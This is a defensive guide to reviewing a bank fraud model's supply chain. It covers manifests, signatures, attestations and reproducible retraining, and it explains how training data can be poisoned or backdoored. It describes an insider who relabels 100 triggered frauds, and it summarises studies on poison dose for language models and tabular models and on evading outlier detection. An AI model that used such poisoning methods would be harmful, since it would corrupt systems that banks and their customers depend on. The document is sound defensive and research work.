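Materiality is how much depends on a model, judged by its purpose and the size of the business it affects. The bank will already have rated the model's materiality for validation, but that rating may reflect the cost of ordinary errors, whereas a security review needs the cost of errors an attacker has chosen. Suppose a gang has 500 stolen cards and can spend $2,000 on each before the cardholder notices. A backdoor in the model is then worth up to $1 million to the gang. If a fixed rule outside the model stops any card after $400 of unusual spending, the figure falls to $200,000. The NCSC recommends considering this kind of control when designing the wider system.

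A low rating doesn't justify skipping review of the model file, because malicious code in the file of even an unimportant marketing model can attack the machine that loads it.

Counting the outside parties who can affect the model, and assessing how much of its output each could affect, gives a better idea of the risk than the percentage of rows or files that came from outside. The processor labelled only 1% of the fraud model's training rows, but every altered label is in that 1%. The text encoder is a single download that processes every merchant name.

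Retraining gives attackers further chances to tamper with a model's training data. In the cases Vassilev and colleagues describe, including attempts to poison Gmail's spam filter with millions of emails, attackers relied on the targets continuing to learn from new data. If, for illustration, each retraining had an independent 1% chance of taking in tampered data unnoticed, the chance of at least one such failure over three years would be about 3% with annual retraining (1 − 0.99^3) and about 30% with monthly retraining (1 − 0.99^36).

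The NCSC says that firms should treat a retrained model as a new one. Taken literally, that would mean a complete review every month, which few banks could staff. A workable compromise is to check the new data, the new model file and the model's behaviour after each retraining, and to confirm that the code, packages and permissions have not changed. The bank would repeat the whole review once a year, or sooner if it changed a supplier or rewrote the training code.

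NIST, the NCSC and MITRE do not set levels of review, so the levels below are a proposal. The 2022 version of the NCSC's guidance advised organisations to apply defences in proportion to the risk and consequences of compromise, and it explicitly did not offer a checklist or grading scheme.

| Level | Starting point | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Low materiality | List of artefacts, owners and write access; record of exact versions; scan of packages for known vulnerabilities; inspection of model files and outside components before loading |
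| Standard | Medium materiality | Basic checks, plus the origin of all data and labels; a search for poisoning in each outside batch; a reading of code changes since the last review; logs of changes to data, code and models |
| Full | High materiality | Standard checks, plus a complete reading of the training code; fresh labels for a sample from each outside source; retraining on a clean machine from the recorded inputs; tests of the finished model for hidden behaviour |

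A model moves up one level if a third party supplies training data, labels or part of the model, or if the firm retrains it more than four times a year. Ordinary software packages don't count, because nearly every model uses them and would therefore move up. A low-materiality marketing model with third-party labels would move up to a standard review. The fraud model starts at the full level because it determines which payments go through.

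A basic review doesn't search for poisoning or test for triggers, so it would probably miss a backdoor planted by an employee. A firm that uses this scheme accepts that risk for its least important models and should record that it has done so.

### The scope for the fraud model

In the table, a feature store is a database of inputs, such as the number of purchases on a card in the past hour, that the bank computes in advance and uses for both training and live scoring. A notebook is a document in which developers run code piece by piece and see the results beside it.

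| Artefact | Who can change it | Worst result | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's transaction records | Data engineers, payment system's service account | Model learns to miss one type of fraud | Compare with the payment system's original records |
| Processor's 20,000 labels | Labellers, processor's managers, bank staff who import the file | Backdoor that approves fraud with the trigger | Trace labels to individuals, relabel a sample, search for poisoning |
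| Labelling tool | Processor's administrators, tool's vendor | Labels change after honest staff enter them | Compare the delivered file with the tool's history |
| Feature store | Data engineers, scheduled programs | False inputs in training, live scoring or both | Recompute a sample from the original transactions |
| Text encoder | Publisher, hub operator, developers | Malicious code runs, or chosen merchant names look safe | Inspect before loading, confirm the publisher, test behaviour |
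| Training code and configuration | Developers, automation account | Code inserts a trigger during training | Read the code and its change history |
| Notebooks | Any developer | Unrecorded edits to data or parameters | Find any output that entered the pipeline and reproduce it |
| Software packages | Maintainers, machine administrators | Theft of data or control of training | Compare installed versions with the approved list |
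| Training machines and accounts | Administrators, cloud provider, anyone with a stolen login | Any result in this table, with the logs erased | Review permissions, and logs held elsewhere |
| Held-out test set | Developers, data engineers | A false score hides the damage | Restrict access and look for copies in the training data |
| Model file | Developers, release account | Someone swaps the file after approval | Compare the approved and deployed files, test for triggers |
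| Change logs and experiment tracker | Developers, administrators | False history misleads the reviewers | Compare with a log the developers cannot edit |

### Common scoping errors

Reviewers often include a dataset but omit its labelling tool. MITRE D3FEND's *Data*, a copy of the ATLAS entry on compromised data, warns that an attacker can poison a private dataset by modifying labels while an outside service is producing them. At the bank, vetting every labeller would not protect the labels if an administrator could overwrite them.

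Feature stores are easy to overlook because they sit between the raw data and the training code, and a different team often runs them. Smith and Ingram note that an attacker who alters a preprocessing step can skew a model's inputs during development or in the deployed system. The original transactions would then look clean, and the training script might too.

A developer may have used a notebook to remove duplicate rows or fix labels, and the corrected file may have gone straight into training. Notebooks go unreviewed because developers think of them as scratch paper. Notebooks from outside sources carry a further risk. MITRE D3FEND's *AI Software* includes configuration files and example notebooks among the components that attackers may target. The NCSC also warns that starting development in a less secure research environment can create vulnerabilities that are hard to remove later.

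Another mistake is to review only the file the training script wrote when the bank deploys a converted copy. Developers often compress neural networks, such as the text encoder, to make them run faster. Smith and Ingram cite research in which compression itself activates malicious behaviour, so the reviewers need to test the compressed version as well as the original.

A scope can also be too long. Batzolis and colleagues acknowledge that the detail of their full scheme, which has 53 units, makes it demanding to use. Reviewers can shorten a list by merging artefacts that the same people can change in the same way, which is why the bank's packages share one row. The processor's labels and its labelling tool have separate rows because a labeller can change the labels, but only an administrator or the vendor can change the tool.

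## Fixing and recording the version under review

Most of the artefacts in the fraud model's scope keep changing while the reviewers work. Data engineers add transactions, developers tidy the training script, and a scheduled program overwrites the feature store every night. If the review takes three weeks and a developer retrains the model in the second week, the findings apply to a model the bank won't use. An attacker could also leave clean files in place for the review and swap one afterwards.

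The bank should therefore first copy the files to storage that developers can read but not change. The feature store is a live database whose contents can change, so someone has to export the rows used in training. Administrators can usually override the restriction on changes, and the model file eventually has to leave that storage to reach the payment system, so the reviewers also need a way to confirm later, wherever the files are, that they are exactly the same.

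### Computing the digests

A cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256 reads a file of any length and returns a fixed-length value called a digest. A SHA-256 digest is 256 bits long, usually written as 64 letters and digits. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) lists two properties a hash function needs: it must be difficult to find two inputs with the same digest, and difficult to find an input that produces a given digest. Without the first property, an attacker could prepare a clean label file and a poisoned one with the same digest, submit the clean one, and later replace it with the poisoned one.

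Changing a single character in a file produces a completely different digest. For example, the SHA-256 digest of the single character "1" begins 6b86b273, and that of "0" begins 5feceb66. If the bank writes fraud as 1 and legitimate as 0, relabelling one transaction in a large file changes one character, and the file's digest changes as much as in this example. Computing a digest only reads a file's bytes, so it is safe even for a model file that would run malicious code when loaded.

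A single digest shows that a file changed but not where. A Merkle tree solves this by computing a digest for each row, then a digest for each pair of digests, and so on until one remains. If the reviewers keep the original tree, they can compare it with the current one from the top down, following the branch that differs, and find an altered row among the processor's 20,000 labels in 15 steps.

Row order matters too. The same transactions sorted differently produce a different digest, so the bank has to fix the order and format of each dataset before computing anything. Gan and Ghodsi avoid the problem for datasets with a method called lattice hashing, which adds up the digests of the individual records:

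LtHash(M₁, …, Mₖ) = h(M₁) + … + h(Mₖ) mod q

Here M₁ to Mₖ are the records, h is a hash function, and "mod q" means the total wraps round at a fixed number q. A sum is the same in any order, so a program can check the data while training shuffles it. The bank can also remove a record from the total by subtracting its digest, without rereading the rest of the file.

### Combining them in a manifest

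A manifest is a list of files with their digests. The fraud model's manifest might look like the table below, with invented digests cut to eight characters. After the bank completes the manifest, someone changes one of the processor's labels from "fraud" to "legitimate", and the reviewers recompute all the digests.

| File | Digest in the manifest | Digest after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's transaction extract | 4c19e07a | unchanged |
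| Processor's labels | 91d3b52e | e807f64c |
| Final training table | 2ab86f10 | unchanged |
| Held-out test set | c75e2d93 | unchanged |
| Text encoder | 08f4a6bd | unchanged |
| Training script and configuration | 5d62c9e1 | unchanged |
| List of package versions | b3907a48 | unchanged |
| Trained model | 76ea15fc | unchanged |
| Manifest as a whole | f12c8b05 | 3d94e7a6 |

If the label file changes, so does its digest, and because the manifest contains that digest, the digest of the whole manifest changes too. Reviewers can therefore check the manifest's digest first and look at individual files only if it differs.

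The unchanged rows also show that the developers built the training table and the model from the old labels. The altered label has therefore not affected this model, but it would affect the next one if the bank retrained from that file. When developers make a legitimate correction, comparing the old and new manifests in the same way shows which files need to be reviewed again.

Reviewers cannot tell from a manifest alone whether a file is missing from it. If a developer corrected some labels in a notebook and nobody listed the notebook, every digest would still match. The reviewers should therefore check the manifest against the scope they drew up earlier. They should also give every converted or compressed copy of the model its own entry, since its digest will differ from the original's.

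### Signing the manifest

Anyone who can edit both a file and the manifest can change the file and update its digest to match. A digital signature on the manifest guards against this. The signer computes the signature from the manifest using a private key, which nobody else should have. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the signature was made with that private key for that manifest.

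The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard format for signing models. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that one signature covers a manifest of all the files in a bundle, which can include datasets and configuration files as well as the model. The signature is stored in a separate file, so signing doesn't require repackaging the model. According to the documentation for the accompanying software library, *model-signing 1.1.1*, the program verifies a bundle by checking the signature, then recomputing the digest of every file and comparing it with the signed one.

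The format works with a firm's existing keys and certificates, or with Sigstore, a free signing service. Sigstore users log in through an identity provider, such as a company's login system, instead of managing a long-lived key. Sigstore records each signature in Rekor, a log that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change old ones. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced that the log's redesigned second version was ready for general use.

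The log helps maintainers detect when someone has used a stolen signing identity. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes a monitoring tool that notifies maintainers of new signatures connected with their packages. A maintainer who is notified of a signature they didn't make knows something is wrong, but only after the false signature exists. A bank might not want its staff's identities in a public log, in which case it could use a private Sigstore installation, which Maruseac and colleagues say the format also supports.

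Whichever method the bank uses, the developers and the account that runs training should not be able to sign the manifest. Otherwise an insider could alter the model and produce a valid signature for the altered version.

Some publishers already sign what they release. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue in the OpenSSF format since March 2025. The bank should look for such a signature on the text encoder before making its own, because the bank's signature covers only what happens after the download.

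### Recording how the files were made

A signed manifest identifies the files but does not record how they were produced. That information belongs in an attestation, a signed statement about how an artefact was made or checked, tied to the artefact's digest. The open-source project in-toto maintains a widely used attestation format. Each statement has a subject (the digests of the files it concerns) and a predicate (the claims about them). Because the subject identifies files by digest rather than by name, nobody can reuse the statement for a different file with the same name.

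*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) lists six kinds of claim about training large language models. The list also fits the fraud model with little adjustment.

| Claim | What the bank would record |
|---|---|
| Data | Digests of the transactions, labels and training table, and how the bank chose the rows |
| Code | The exact version of the training script and configuration |
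| Environment | Package versions and the digest of the container image, the packaged software environment in which training ran |
| Settings | Learning rate, number of trees or layers, and the random seed |
| Computer | Type of processor or GPU, with driver versions |
| Run | Start and end times, and digests of the training log and the finished model |

Ideally, the system that runs training creates these claims automatically, because a developer who fills in the form afterwards may forget which package version was installed or may have a reason to misstate it.

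SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of graded requirements for making software in a way that others can check, using attestations as evidence. SLSA (2025) announced version 1.2, which added a source code track to the existing build track, while tracks for build environments and dependencies were still in development. Level 2 of the source track concerns the history of the code, and level 3 requires continuous technical controls. Tan and colleagues point out that SLSA and Sigstore largely overlook where data came from, so the bank could reach a high level for its training script without knowing where the 20,000 labels came from.

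Bills of materials, which US device makers already submit for their software, can also cover a model's data and components. They resemble a manifest but add details such as suppliers, licences and dependencies between parts. The two main formats are CycloneDX and SPDX. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) publishes CycloneDX 1.7 as a formal standard that can describe machine-learning models, among other things. SPDX has profiles for AI models and datasets, which the SPDX AI Working Group maintains.

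CISA (2026), the US cyber-security agency, sets out minimum contents for a software bill of materials and notes that AI systems may need more. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* reports that 17 other organisations joined in the guidance, which increases the basic fields from seven to 17 and adds digests and signatures. The guidance creates no new legal duty.

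These projects change often, so a reviewer should record which versions the bank used. in-toto's *Specifications* still lists version 1.0 of the attestation framework as stable, but GitLab's *Go*, an update notice for programmers, includes the release notes for version 1.2.0. That release added a standard way to record the result of a check, which suits a security review. CycloneDX planned to release version 2.0 in autumn 2026 and expected Ecma's approval in December. In January, SPDX (2026) released a candidate for version 3.1 for testing only.

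| Project | What it does | Version |
|---|---|---|
| OpenSSF Model Signing | Covers all of a model's files with one signature | Library 1.1.1 |
| Sigstore | Links signatures to login identities and logs them | Rekor v2 |
| in-toto | Provides the format for attestations | 1.2.0 |
| SLSA | Grades how securely people write and build software | 1.2 |
| CycloneDX | Lists components | 1.7, with 2.0 due |
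| SPDX | Lists components, with profiles for AI and datasets | 3.0, with 3.1 in testing |

### A gate that enforces the records

Signatures and attestations are useful only if they are checked. Tan and colleagues propose an automatic gate that every artefact must pass before it enters training or deployment. The gate checks the artefact's format, verifies any signatures and attestations, and scans packages and model files for malicious code. If the firm has the tools, the gate can also use results from a trial run in an isolated environment. It then allows, quarantines or blocks the artefact and records the decision.

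The worked example resembles the bank's text encoder. A team downloads a model from a public hub. The model has no signing identity, and its file format allows code to run on loading. The gate quarantines the model and lists the steps that would release it, such as converting it to a safer format or obtaining a signature. If a trial load then starts unexpected programs or tries to contact an outside server, the gate can block the model altogether.

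The processor's label file would probably pass Tan and colleagues' gate. It is an ordinary, validly formatted table, and the processor could supply a signature and a complete attestation for it even with all 100 altered labels included. Tan and colleagues accept that their gate cannot reliably detect backdoors and say that detecting them may require tests specific to the model's task.

The four-page paper describes the gate's design and a plan for testing it, but reports no results. The planned tests use a malicious package, harmful files from model hubs and models with backdoors. They measure coverage as the share of attack steps at which at least one rule reacts. A gate that quarantined everything would score 100% on that measure, so the planned count of false alarms on harmless files matters just as much. If a bank quarantined every unsigned download, its developers would soon ask for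 exceptions.

### Recording training automatically

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a working system for the earlier step, creating the records. Developers submit a dataset, a model and settings to a training platform, but they cannot log in to the platform or run their own code on it. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, computes digests of the inputs and outputs, and signs an in-toto attestation and a CycloneDX bill of materials. Developers never write the record, so they have much less opportunity to falsify it.

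Producing the record took little time. Training for five epochs, or passes through the data, took 13.1 seconds on average, and the record added 0.39 seconds, or 3%. With 100 epochs, training took 230.8 seconds and the record 0.38 seconds, less than 0.2%. But extra epochs don't make the files larger, so these timings don't show how recording time grows with the size of the dataset. They also came from one machine with a consumer graphics card, so a bank should time the process on its own files.

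The restrictions on developers are a bigger drawback than the computing time. AIBoMGen supports only one machine-learning library, TensorFlow, and only approved training procedures, so the bank's developers could not use their own training script until someone had vetted it and built it into the platform. The system also signs everything with a single key, and anyone who stole that key could forge the record of any model. Vandendriessche and colleagues recommend keeping keys in dedicated hardware and replacing them regularly. They call the system a proof of concept that is not ready for production.

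### Checking files each time they load

A file can still change between the check and its use. Gan and Ghodsi designed Sentry to close most of that gap by verifying models and datasets as they arrive in the memory of a GPU, the type of processor that trains most large models. Verification on an ordinary processor can be slow, and they report that hashing GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, takes up to 26 seconds.

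Sentry hashed models up to 269 times faster than an ordinary processor and authenticated datasets up to 180 times faster. The 269-fold gain was with SHA-3, a hash function that ordinary processors run relatively slowly. With the more common SHA-256, for which many processors have special instructions, the gain on the main test machine was between 1.1 and 30 times. The 180-fold gain covers only authentication. The whole process of loading, checking and preparing data was up to 27 times faster for images and up to 10 times faster for text.

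The bank doesn't need this speed. If each transaction takes up 500 bytes, the bank's two million training rows occupy one gigabyte. At the rate of 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, which occupies about 8.6 gigabytes, an ordinary processor would hash the bank's data in about three seconds. Sentry would be more useful for a firm that loads very large models many times a day on NVIDIA GPUs, the only kind Sentry supports. Sentry also relies on the machines that do the signing and checking being secure. An attacker who controls the training machine could turn the check off.

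### What a signature proves

A valid signature and matching digests show that the files have not changed since someone with the private key signed them. Like a plain digest, a signature does not reveal earlier changes. Vandendriessche and colleagues say that "malicious but valid datasets" will evade their system because it does not examine the quality of the data or the intent behind it. Reviewers look for the 100 altered labels when they examine the training data.

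The time of signing therefore affects whom a match can rule out. If the processor signs the label file as it leaves the labelling tool and the bank verifies the signature after import, a match rules out tampering by the bank's import staff, unless they had the processor's key. Any investigation can then concentrate on the labellers, the managers and the tool's administrators. If the bank signs only after the import, a match rules out none of these people.

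An outdated model can still have a valid signature. An attacker who knows a weakness in last year's fraud model, for example, could put it back into service, and it would pass a signature check. Whoever checks the deployed model must therefore compare its digest with that of the version under review, as well as verifying the signature.

### Retraining from the recorded inputs

A complete set of signed records does not prove that the recorded data and code produced the model. Someone may have edited the parameters after training, or trained on an extra dataset without recording it. Reviewers can test this by retraining the model from the recorded inputs on a clean machine. Retraining does not expose poisoned labels, because the same labels will produce the same backdoor.

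The clearest result would be a retrained model with the same digest as the original. The reviewers should compute both digests from the parameters rather than from the saved file, because some file formats include the time of saving. They also need the original random seed, the number that determines "random" choices such as the order of the rows. Even then, the digests may differ because of how computers round numbers.

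In the 32-bit arithmetic common in machine learning, the order of operations can change the result of a sum. Computing 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 from left to right gives 0, because numbers that large are stored in steps of eight and the 1 is lost in rounding. Doing the subtraction before adding the 1 gives 1. GPUs split long sums into thousands of parts and combine them in an order that depends on the hardware. *Hawkeye* (2026) gives an example of a computation that produces 0 on one NVIDIA GPU and 0.0020 on another. Training repeats such operations many times, and *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) notes that differences this small can lead to meaningfully different models.

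*OPEN-1B* (2026) distinguishes deterministic computation, which gives the same result every time on the same machine in the same environment, from reproducible computation, which gives exactly the same result on different hardware. People often confuse the two. Reproducibility is harder to achieve, and most machine-learning software has a setting only for determinism.

Many models can be trained deterministically on one type of machine. *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization* (2026) trained medical models twice on the same hardware and got identical parameters. For one network, replacing a single non-deterministic operation added about 1% to training time, compared with 20–30% for PyTorch's general deterministic setting. The paper compared parameters using MD5 hashes. Attackers can create two files with the same MD5 hash, so a security review should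 use SHA-256 instead. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) warns that deterministic settings are necessary but not sufficient for a "regulatory-grade audit", partly because results can vary between versions of NVIDIA's software, so the attestation should include the GPU type and driver versions. An exact match should be easier to get if the fraud model consists of decision trees trained on a CPU.

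Some large models can now be reproduced exactly across different hardware. *CertiSum* (2026) makes training bit-for-bit identical on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, often runs faster than a common higher-precision method, and lists audits as one use. *OPEN-1B* includes a tool for rechecking any step of its initial training run on ordinary GPUs or processors. A reviewer can rely on methods like these only if the developers used them in the original run.

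When reviewers cannot reproduce a result exactly, they can accept one that is close enough. *TAO* (2025) sets an error limit for each type of operation, based on rounding theory and measured errors. If two parties disagree about a result, the method narrows the dispute to one operation, which takes little computation to recheck. It doesn't require special hardware or exact repeatability. To apply it to training, however, the bank would probably have to save intermediate results during the original run, which few developers do by default.

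A cruder option is to compare the two finished models' predictions. Suppose honest retraining typically changes the prediction for 400 of the 200,000 test transactions. The reviewers would accept an original that differed from the retrained model on about 400. This comparison could expose a model trained on quite different data, but not a carefully designed backdoor. On the earlier assumptions, the test set contains on average only 0.01 frauds with the trigger, so the backdoor would have almost no effect on the count.

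The bank can avoid the comparison by deploying the retrained model instead of the original. Any edits to the original's parameters then no longer matter, but the validators have to test the new file, and any poison in the recorded data is still there.

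## Examining the training data for poisoning

To find the 100 altered labels in the fraud model's data, reviewers have to check where each row came from, whether its label is right, and whether some rows have more in common than chance would explain.

Reviewers trace each source, compare digests with the supplier's, audit the labels, look for unusual groups of records, and retrain the model without a suspect source. These checks are listed roughly from least to most effort. Which ones can succeed depends on the form the poisoning takes.

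### Forms of poisoning

The simplest form of poisoning is changing labels. Changing a small share of them at random does little harm. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* tested this on two tabular foundation models used to recognise malicious network traffic. Such models learn from many other tables in advance, then take a few thousand labelled rows as input at prediction time instead of training on them. With 5% of those labels wrong, both models still classified over 99% of clean test rows correctly. With 20% wrong, one fell to 98.9% and the other to 88.2%.

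An attacker can also add records, such as invented transactions or web pages full of false claims, or remove them. If someone deletes every example of one kind of fraud, the model never learns to recognise it, and an audit of the remaining labels will find nothing wrong.

A trigger pattern makes a small number of changes much more effective, because the model learns the same thing from every altered row. At the bank, the gang could make 100 fraudulent purchases that carry the trigger, and an accomplice at the processor could mark them legitimate. The labels would be false, but every transaction would be real and match the payment system's records.

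Poison is hardest to find when its labels look correct. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* cites a backdoor for tabular data that adds a trigger to the rows without changing their labels. The paper also tested a weaker attacker, who could choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows the model saw but couldn't edit them. This had no systematic effect on accuracy, even when the attacker chose 20% of the rows. The experiment measured overall accuracy, so it does not rule out a subtler effect on particular inputs.

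| Form | What a reviewer could notice | Most promising check |
|---|---|---|
| Changed labels | The label is wrong | Label a sample again |
| Added records | No original record exists | Match rows to the source system |
| Removed records | The total is too low | Compare row counts with the source system |
| Trigger with false labels | Wrong labels on rows that share a pattern | Audit by labeller, retrain without the source |
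| Trigger with correct labels | A shared pattern only | Search for unusual groups, test the finished model |

### How much poison is enough

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., October 2025) reports the largest experiment on poison dose. A team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text. Each document contained a trigger phrase followed by random words, so that a poisoned model would produce gibberish whenever the phrase appeared.

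The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and at none with 100. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the text for a 600-million-parameter model but only 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share when the team trained existing models further, even as the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000.

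The bank can't assume that 1,999,900 clean rows will cancel the effect of 100 poisoned ones.

The figure of 250 may not carry over to card transactions. A poisoned document contained about 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words) on average, while a card transaction has perhaps a few dozen values, so the attack's failure with 100 documents doesn't show that 100 poisoned transactions would be safe. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor.

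In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, researchers used false medical claims to simulate an attack on the Pile, a popular collection of training text, according to NYU Langone, the hospital system where they work. Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025) report in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* that misinformation amounting to 0.001% of the training data raised harmful answers by 4.8% without changing scores on standard benchmarks. Screening the answers against a database of medical facts caught 91.9% of the harmful ones, but nearly one flag in five was a false alarm.

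This result matters most to firms that train language models on text from the open web, where anyone can publish. About 27% of the medical concepts in the dataset came from unmoderated web sources. For a maker of X-ray software that gets its images from a few hospitals, the risk depends instead on who can alter those images and labels. The percentage is also a poor measure of the work an attacker faces, because 0.001% can be a great deal of text in a web-sized collection but only 20 transactions in the bank's two million rows.

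Work on tabular data is more relevant to banks and insurers. Tajalli and colleagues poisoned five datasets, and in most cases, poisoning 1% of the data made the attack succeed more than 90% of the time. One of the datasets contains 284,807 card transactions, of which about 0.2% are fraud. On this dataset, XGBoost classified 99.93% of inputs with the trigger as fraud when that was the attacker's aim.

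A fraudster instead wants the model to classify fraud as legitimate. The reported success rate for that was 99.87%, but a model without a backdoor could score nearly as well unless the test used only fraud. This is because Tajalli and colleagues define success as the share of all inputs with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen class, and about 99.8% of the transactions are legitimate anyway. The poisoning rate was also high compared with the bank's case. One per cent of the bank's training data would be 20,000 rows, 200 times as many as the gang altered.

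*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* tested two models with only ten poisoned rows among 2,000. One classified 95.9% of malicious traffic containing the trigger as harmless, and the other 99.7%. But the trigger consisted of values far outside the normal range, which a simple range check would find. The XGBoost model used for comparison was trained only on clean data, so the comparison did not test how poisoning affects decision trees.

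Alparslan (2026), in *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, did poison tree-based models, and with a single row. The attacker knows in advance the exact values of the case they want misjudged and puts a copy of it, with the wrong label, into the data. Across 30 datasets, with at most 2,400 rows of training data each, one such copy reversed the following shares of predictions that had been correct:

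| Model | Correct predictions reversed by one copy |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 98.7% |
| TabPFN, a tabular foundation model | 65% |
| TabICL, a tabular foundation model | 53% |
| CatBoost, which combines decision trees | 52% |
| Logistic regression | 1.8% |

Adding the same copy with its correct label reversed almost no predictions, and the two foundation models' performance on other rows hardly changed. This attack is a serious risk for a lender or insurer if one person can both record past cases and submit their own application. It is less of a risk for card fraud, because a gang would struggle to predict every value of a future transaction, including inputs the bank computes itself, such as recent spending. Real tables also often contain genuine duplicates, and no single false copy succeeded against a foundation model when the data already contained the same row with its true label.

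None of these experiments trained decision trees on data with 100 poisoned rows among two million. That many could plausibly be enough, because a tree can use just a few splits to separate a small group of rows that share a pattern. A minimum group size of, say, 500 rows, if the developers had set one, would make this harder. The bank can test this itself. In a copy of the training data, reviewers mark 100 frauds with an invented pattern, change their labels to "legitimate", train a model and count how many marked frauds it misses. They can also run the checks below on the copy to see which ones find the altered rows. Afterwards they should destroy the copy and the model so that neither can reach the payment system.

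### Tracing the sources

Each row in the training table needs a recorded source, and each label needs the name or ID number of whoever assigned it. Reviewers match the rows to the original records and compare the totals. If they don't match, someone may have added or removed rows. Developers often remove rows for good reasons, such as missing values, so reviewers should check that the training code accounts for the difference.

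Knowing who assigned each label makes some attacks easy to detect. Suppose the bank sends the processor its harder cases, of which 10% are fraud, and ten labellers each receive 2,000 at random. Each should report about 200 frauds, with a typical chance variation of about 13. A labeller who changed 100 frauds to "legitimate" would report only about 100, a shortfall of more than seven times the typical variation. If an administrator instead spread those 100 changes evenly across the ten labellers, each would appear to have reported about 190, which is within the typical variation. The comparison depends on random assignment, because a labeller who specialises in one type of merchant may honestly report less fraud.

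The reviewers next compare the digest of the label file with the one the processor computed when it exported the file. They should get the processor's digest by a separate route, because someone who replaced the file in transit could also replace a digest sent with it. A match shows only that the delivered file is the one the processor exported. The bank later combined the labels with its own transactions in the training table, which has a different digest, so reviewers need to match the table to the label file by transaction number and compare the labels row by row. Every difference should have a recorded reason.

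### Auditing the labels

Even if the digests match, someone may have changed labels before the data was exported. The direct way to find a false label is to have a second person label the transaction without seeing the first label. That person should also have evidence the original labeller lacked, such as whether the customer later disputed the payment.

The bank can't afford to repeat all the work, so it takes a random sample. If m of N records are altered and the auditors check n, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered record is approximately:

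P = 1 − (1 − n/N)^m

Each altered record has a probability of 1 − n/N of being left out of a sample of n records from N, and the audit misses the poisoning only if all m altered records are left out. If 100 of the bank's 2,000,000 records are altered and the audit samples 1,000, the probability P that the sample includes at least one altered record is 1 − 0.9995^100, or about 5%.

| Sample taken from | Records checked | Chance of including an altered one |
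|---|---|---|
| All 2,000,000 training records | 1,000 | About 5% |
| All 2,000,000 training records | 59,000 | About 95% |
| The processor's 20,000 | 590 | About 95% |
| The processor's 20,000 | 1,000 | About 99.4% |

Limiting the sample to the processor's batch gives the same confidence with a hundredth of the work, which is the practical reason for tracing sources first. But if a member of the bank's staff altered 100 labels elsewhere in the data, the 1,000 checks on the processor's work would miss them. A full review should therefore take a separate sample from every source whose labels someone could have changed.

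The figures in the table also depend on auditors recognising every altered label they see. Fraud designed to look legitimate may deceive the auditor too. If auditors recognise only one altered label in five, the chance of finding at least one in the sample of 1,000 falls from 99.4% to about 63%.

If an attacker has altered 0.5% of the labels and honest labellers get 2% wrong, a sample of 1,000 would contain about five altered labels and 20 ordinary mistakes. An auditor who reported only the combined 2.5% error rate would have found the altered labels without recognising the attack. The reviewers should sort the errors by labeller, date, merchant and direction (fraud marked legitimate, or the reverse). Five frauds marked legitimate by the same person justify checking everything else that person labelled.

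If auditors check 1,000 of the 20,000 labels and can recognise every false one, finding none is good evidence that fewer than about 60 were altered. It doesn't rule out ten, because a sample of that size would include at least one of ten altered labels only 40% of the time. A label audit also can't find poisoned records whose labels are correct, however many records it covers.

### Looking for unusual groups of records

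Ordinary database queries can find some groups of suspicious rows. Reviewers should look for identical rows with different labels, values outside the normal range, and rare combinations of values that nearly always have the same label. Alparslan checked each new case for duplicates at prediction time. The check found every false copy in the experiment, but it also flagged about 2% of rows when there was no attack. It would have missed a copy that differed slightly from its target.

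Comparing sources can expose a trigger made of valid values. If the bank's trigger normally occurs in one transaction in 100,000, the processor's batch should contain about 0.2 such transactions, but it contains at least 100. However, it is hard to know which combination to count. With 50 columns there are 19,600 ways to choose three, each with many possible values, and a batch of hard cases will differ from ordinary transactions in many ways unrelated to poisoning. Tajalli and colleagues kept their triggers close to common values and report that the attack got past popular outlier detection methods.

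Two methods from 2018 look for groups of similar rows in a neural network's representations of the data instead of in the raw data. A representation is the list of numbers that a layer of the network produces when it processes an input. If a trigger strongly affects the network's answer, rows that contain it may have similar representations even when they look unrelated in the original table.

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, search for poison among the rows with one label at a time. They train a network on the suspect data, take a representation of each row from one of the later layers, and give row i an outlier score:

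τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)²

R(xᵢ) is the row's representation, R̄ is the average representation of all rows with the same label, and v is the direction in which the representations vary most (the top singular vector of the centred representations). The score is the squared distance between the row and the average along v. For example, suppose each representation has two numbers, the average is (2, 5), and v points along the first number. Only the first number then affects the score, so a row at (3, 9) scores (3 − 2)² = 1, and a row at (8, 5) scores (8 − 2)² = 36.

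The reviewers then remove the rows with the highest scores and retrain. Tran and colleagues remove one and a half times as many rows as they think an attacker could have poisoned, so the method always discards some clean data. They tested it on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images per category. As few as 250 poisoned images made the network misclassify over 90% of test images with the trigger. After they removed the highest-scoring rows and retrained the network, the misclassification rate was within one percentage point of a clean network's.

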